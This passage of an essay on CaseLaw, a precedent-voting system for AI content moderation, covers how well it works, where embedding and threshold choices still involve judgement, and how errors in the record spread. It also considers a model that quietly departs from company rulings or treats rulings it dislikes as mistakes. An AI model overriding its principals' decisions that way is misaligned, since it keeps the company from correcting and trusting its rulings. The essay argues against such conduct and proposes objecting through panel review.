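A small record would work much less well. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 83.8% with 40,000 cases and 64.0% with 1,000. It also fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many stored cases as the rarest. A body that issues 20 considered rulings a year could not run CaseLaw on those rulings alone.

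Voting also differs from how courts use precedent. A new ruling from the company's highest appeals panel would get one vote, the same as a routine decision from years ago, so three old cases could outvote it. The new ruling would prevail only if someone found the old cases and relabeled them.

#### Where trained judgement remains

CaseLaw removes the language model's verdict, but training still affects three earlier choices.

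NoteCap determines what goes into the description. If it recorded that the customer had bronchitis but left out when she reported it, the vote could not depend on the reporting date. On a balanced set of posts, the system recognised 85.2% of unsafe ones when it used NoteCap's descriptions and 64.6% when it used the original content without a description. With NoteCap's descriptions, the five closest cases stayed the same over five runs, whereas with GPT-6.1-sol's descriptions they changed for about 8 to 12% of posts.

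The embedding model determines which cases count as similar, but cases with similar wording can have opposite meanings. Ye and colleagues found that a small embedding model put paraphrases and contradictions of the same sentence into one overlapping cluster, and a larger model separated them only partly. "She reported it before the due date" and "she reported it after the due date" could therefore get similar embeddings, even though the outcome of the case depends on which is true.

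A high threshold restricts a ruling to near-copies of the original case, while a low one applies it to a wide range of cases. A court would decide how widely a ruling applies by interpreting its reasons, but Lu and colleagues set each threshold by testing how well it caught violations without flagging safe posts. CaseLaw stores the reasons for each decision only for people who audit the system, and doesn't use them in the vote.

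A company can inspect and correct these choices more easily than a model's disposition, because it can read the description and see which cases were counted in the vote. But the choices still involve judgement, and an error in any of them can lead to the wrong ruling.

### When the record is wrong

The more firmly a record binds, the more firmly its mistakes bind too. Let p be the share of conflict cases in which the company, on reflection, would want its ruling applied, and o the override rate. If the design treats good and bad rulings alike, the share of conflict cases it gets wrong is

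p(1 − o) + (1 − p)o

| Rulings the company would stand by | Wrong decisions at 20% override | Wrong decisions at 95% override |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 14% |
| 40% | 44% | 59% |

Binding the model more firmly to past rulings helps if the company would stand by more than half of the rulings in conflict cases, and hurts otherwise. Even in the first row, about two-thirds of the errors that remain at 95% occur because the model faithfully applies a bad ruling.

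A good record doesn't necessarily belong in the first row, because the cases where it conflicts with the model aren't a random sample of the record. Suppose that in 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes, the rulings are right in 950 and the unaided model is right in 900, with independent errors. They disagree in 140 cases, and the ruling is right in 95 of those, or 68%. If the model were right in 970 cases, the ruling would be right in only 37% of the disagreements.

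This is a good argument for leaving a capable model some room to object, though it applies to some mistakes more than others. A model can be more accurate than the record about whether someone entered the wrong outcome, the law has changed, or a ruling is forged. But if it is up to the company whether to excuse illnesses reported late, the model can't be more accurate about that in the same sense. A model that confuses these two kinds of question will treat rulings it dislikes as mistakes.

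Labelling errors can also spread to later decisions. CaseLaw collects cases from daily operation and adds a batch to the library once moderators agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. Up to about one label in 20 could be wrong, and each wrong label then counts as a vote on later posts. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can magnify shared labelling errors. Having a model re-decide stored cases would catch some of these errors, but it would also undo some deliberate rulings.

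Injustice is harder to detect than error, because an unjust ruling may be recorded correctly and apply as its author intended. The flu ruling may have seemed fair until a customer with no phone and no family was too ill to leave bed for the week before her due date. A person applying the rule would notice the problem, but a vote among stored cases would detect it only if the description happened to include those facts and no similar case reached its threshold. People who favour discretion can reasonably argue that such cases call for judgement.

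### Objecting without overruling

A model can object to a precedent without having the power to depart from it. Lower-court judges do this when they apply a binding precedent, explain why they think it is wrong, and leave a higher court to change it. The company could do the same by running the model once without the rulings and comparing its decision with the outcome the record requires. If the two differ, the record's outcome stands for now, and the company sends the case to a person or panel with the power to overrule. The internal court that Darmon and Reed propose could hear these cases.

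This arrangement also improves the record. If the panel upholds the flu ruling, the company can stop referring cases that raise the same objection. If the panel overrules it, the company changes the stored outcome, which benefits every later case. If a model instead departs from a ruling without telling anyone, that customer may get a better result, but the ruling still applies to everyone else.

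Panel review has drawbacks. In the example above, 140 of 1,000 cases would go to the panel at first, and busy reviewers may approve whatever the record produced. Delay can also decide a case, since a customer whose electricity is about to be cut off gains little from a panel that meets next month.

For decisions that are serious and hard to reverse, the company could therefore let the model suspend a ruling until someone has looked at the case. Suspending a ruling gives the model less power than overturning it would. The company would also need a default for when nobody answers in time, such as leaving the customer's electricity on. The company should choose that default itself, because a model that chose it could get its preferred result just by objecting.
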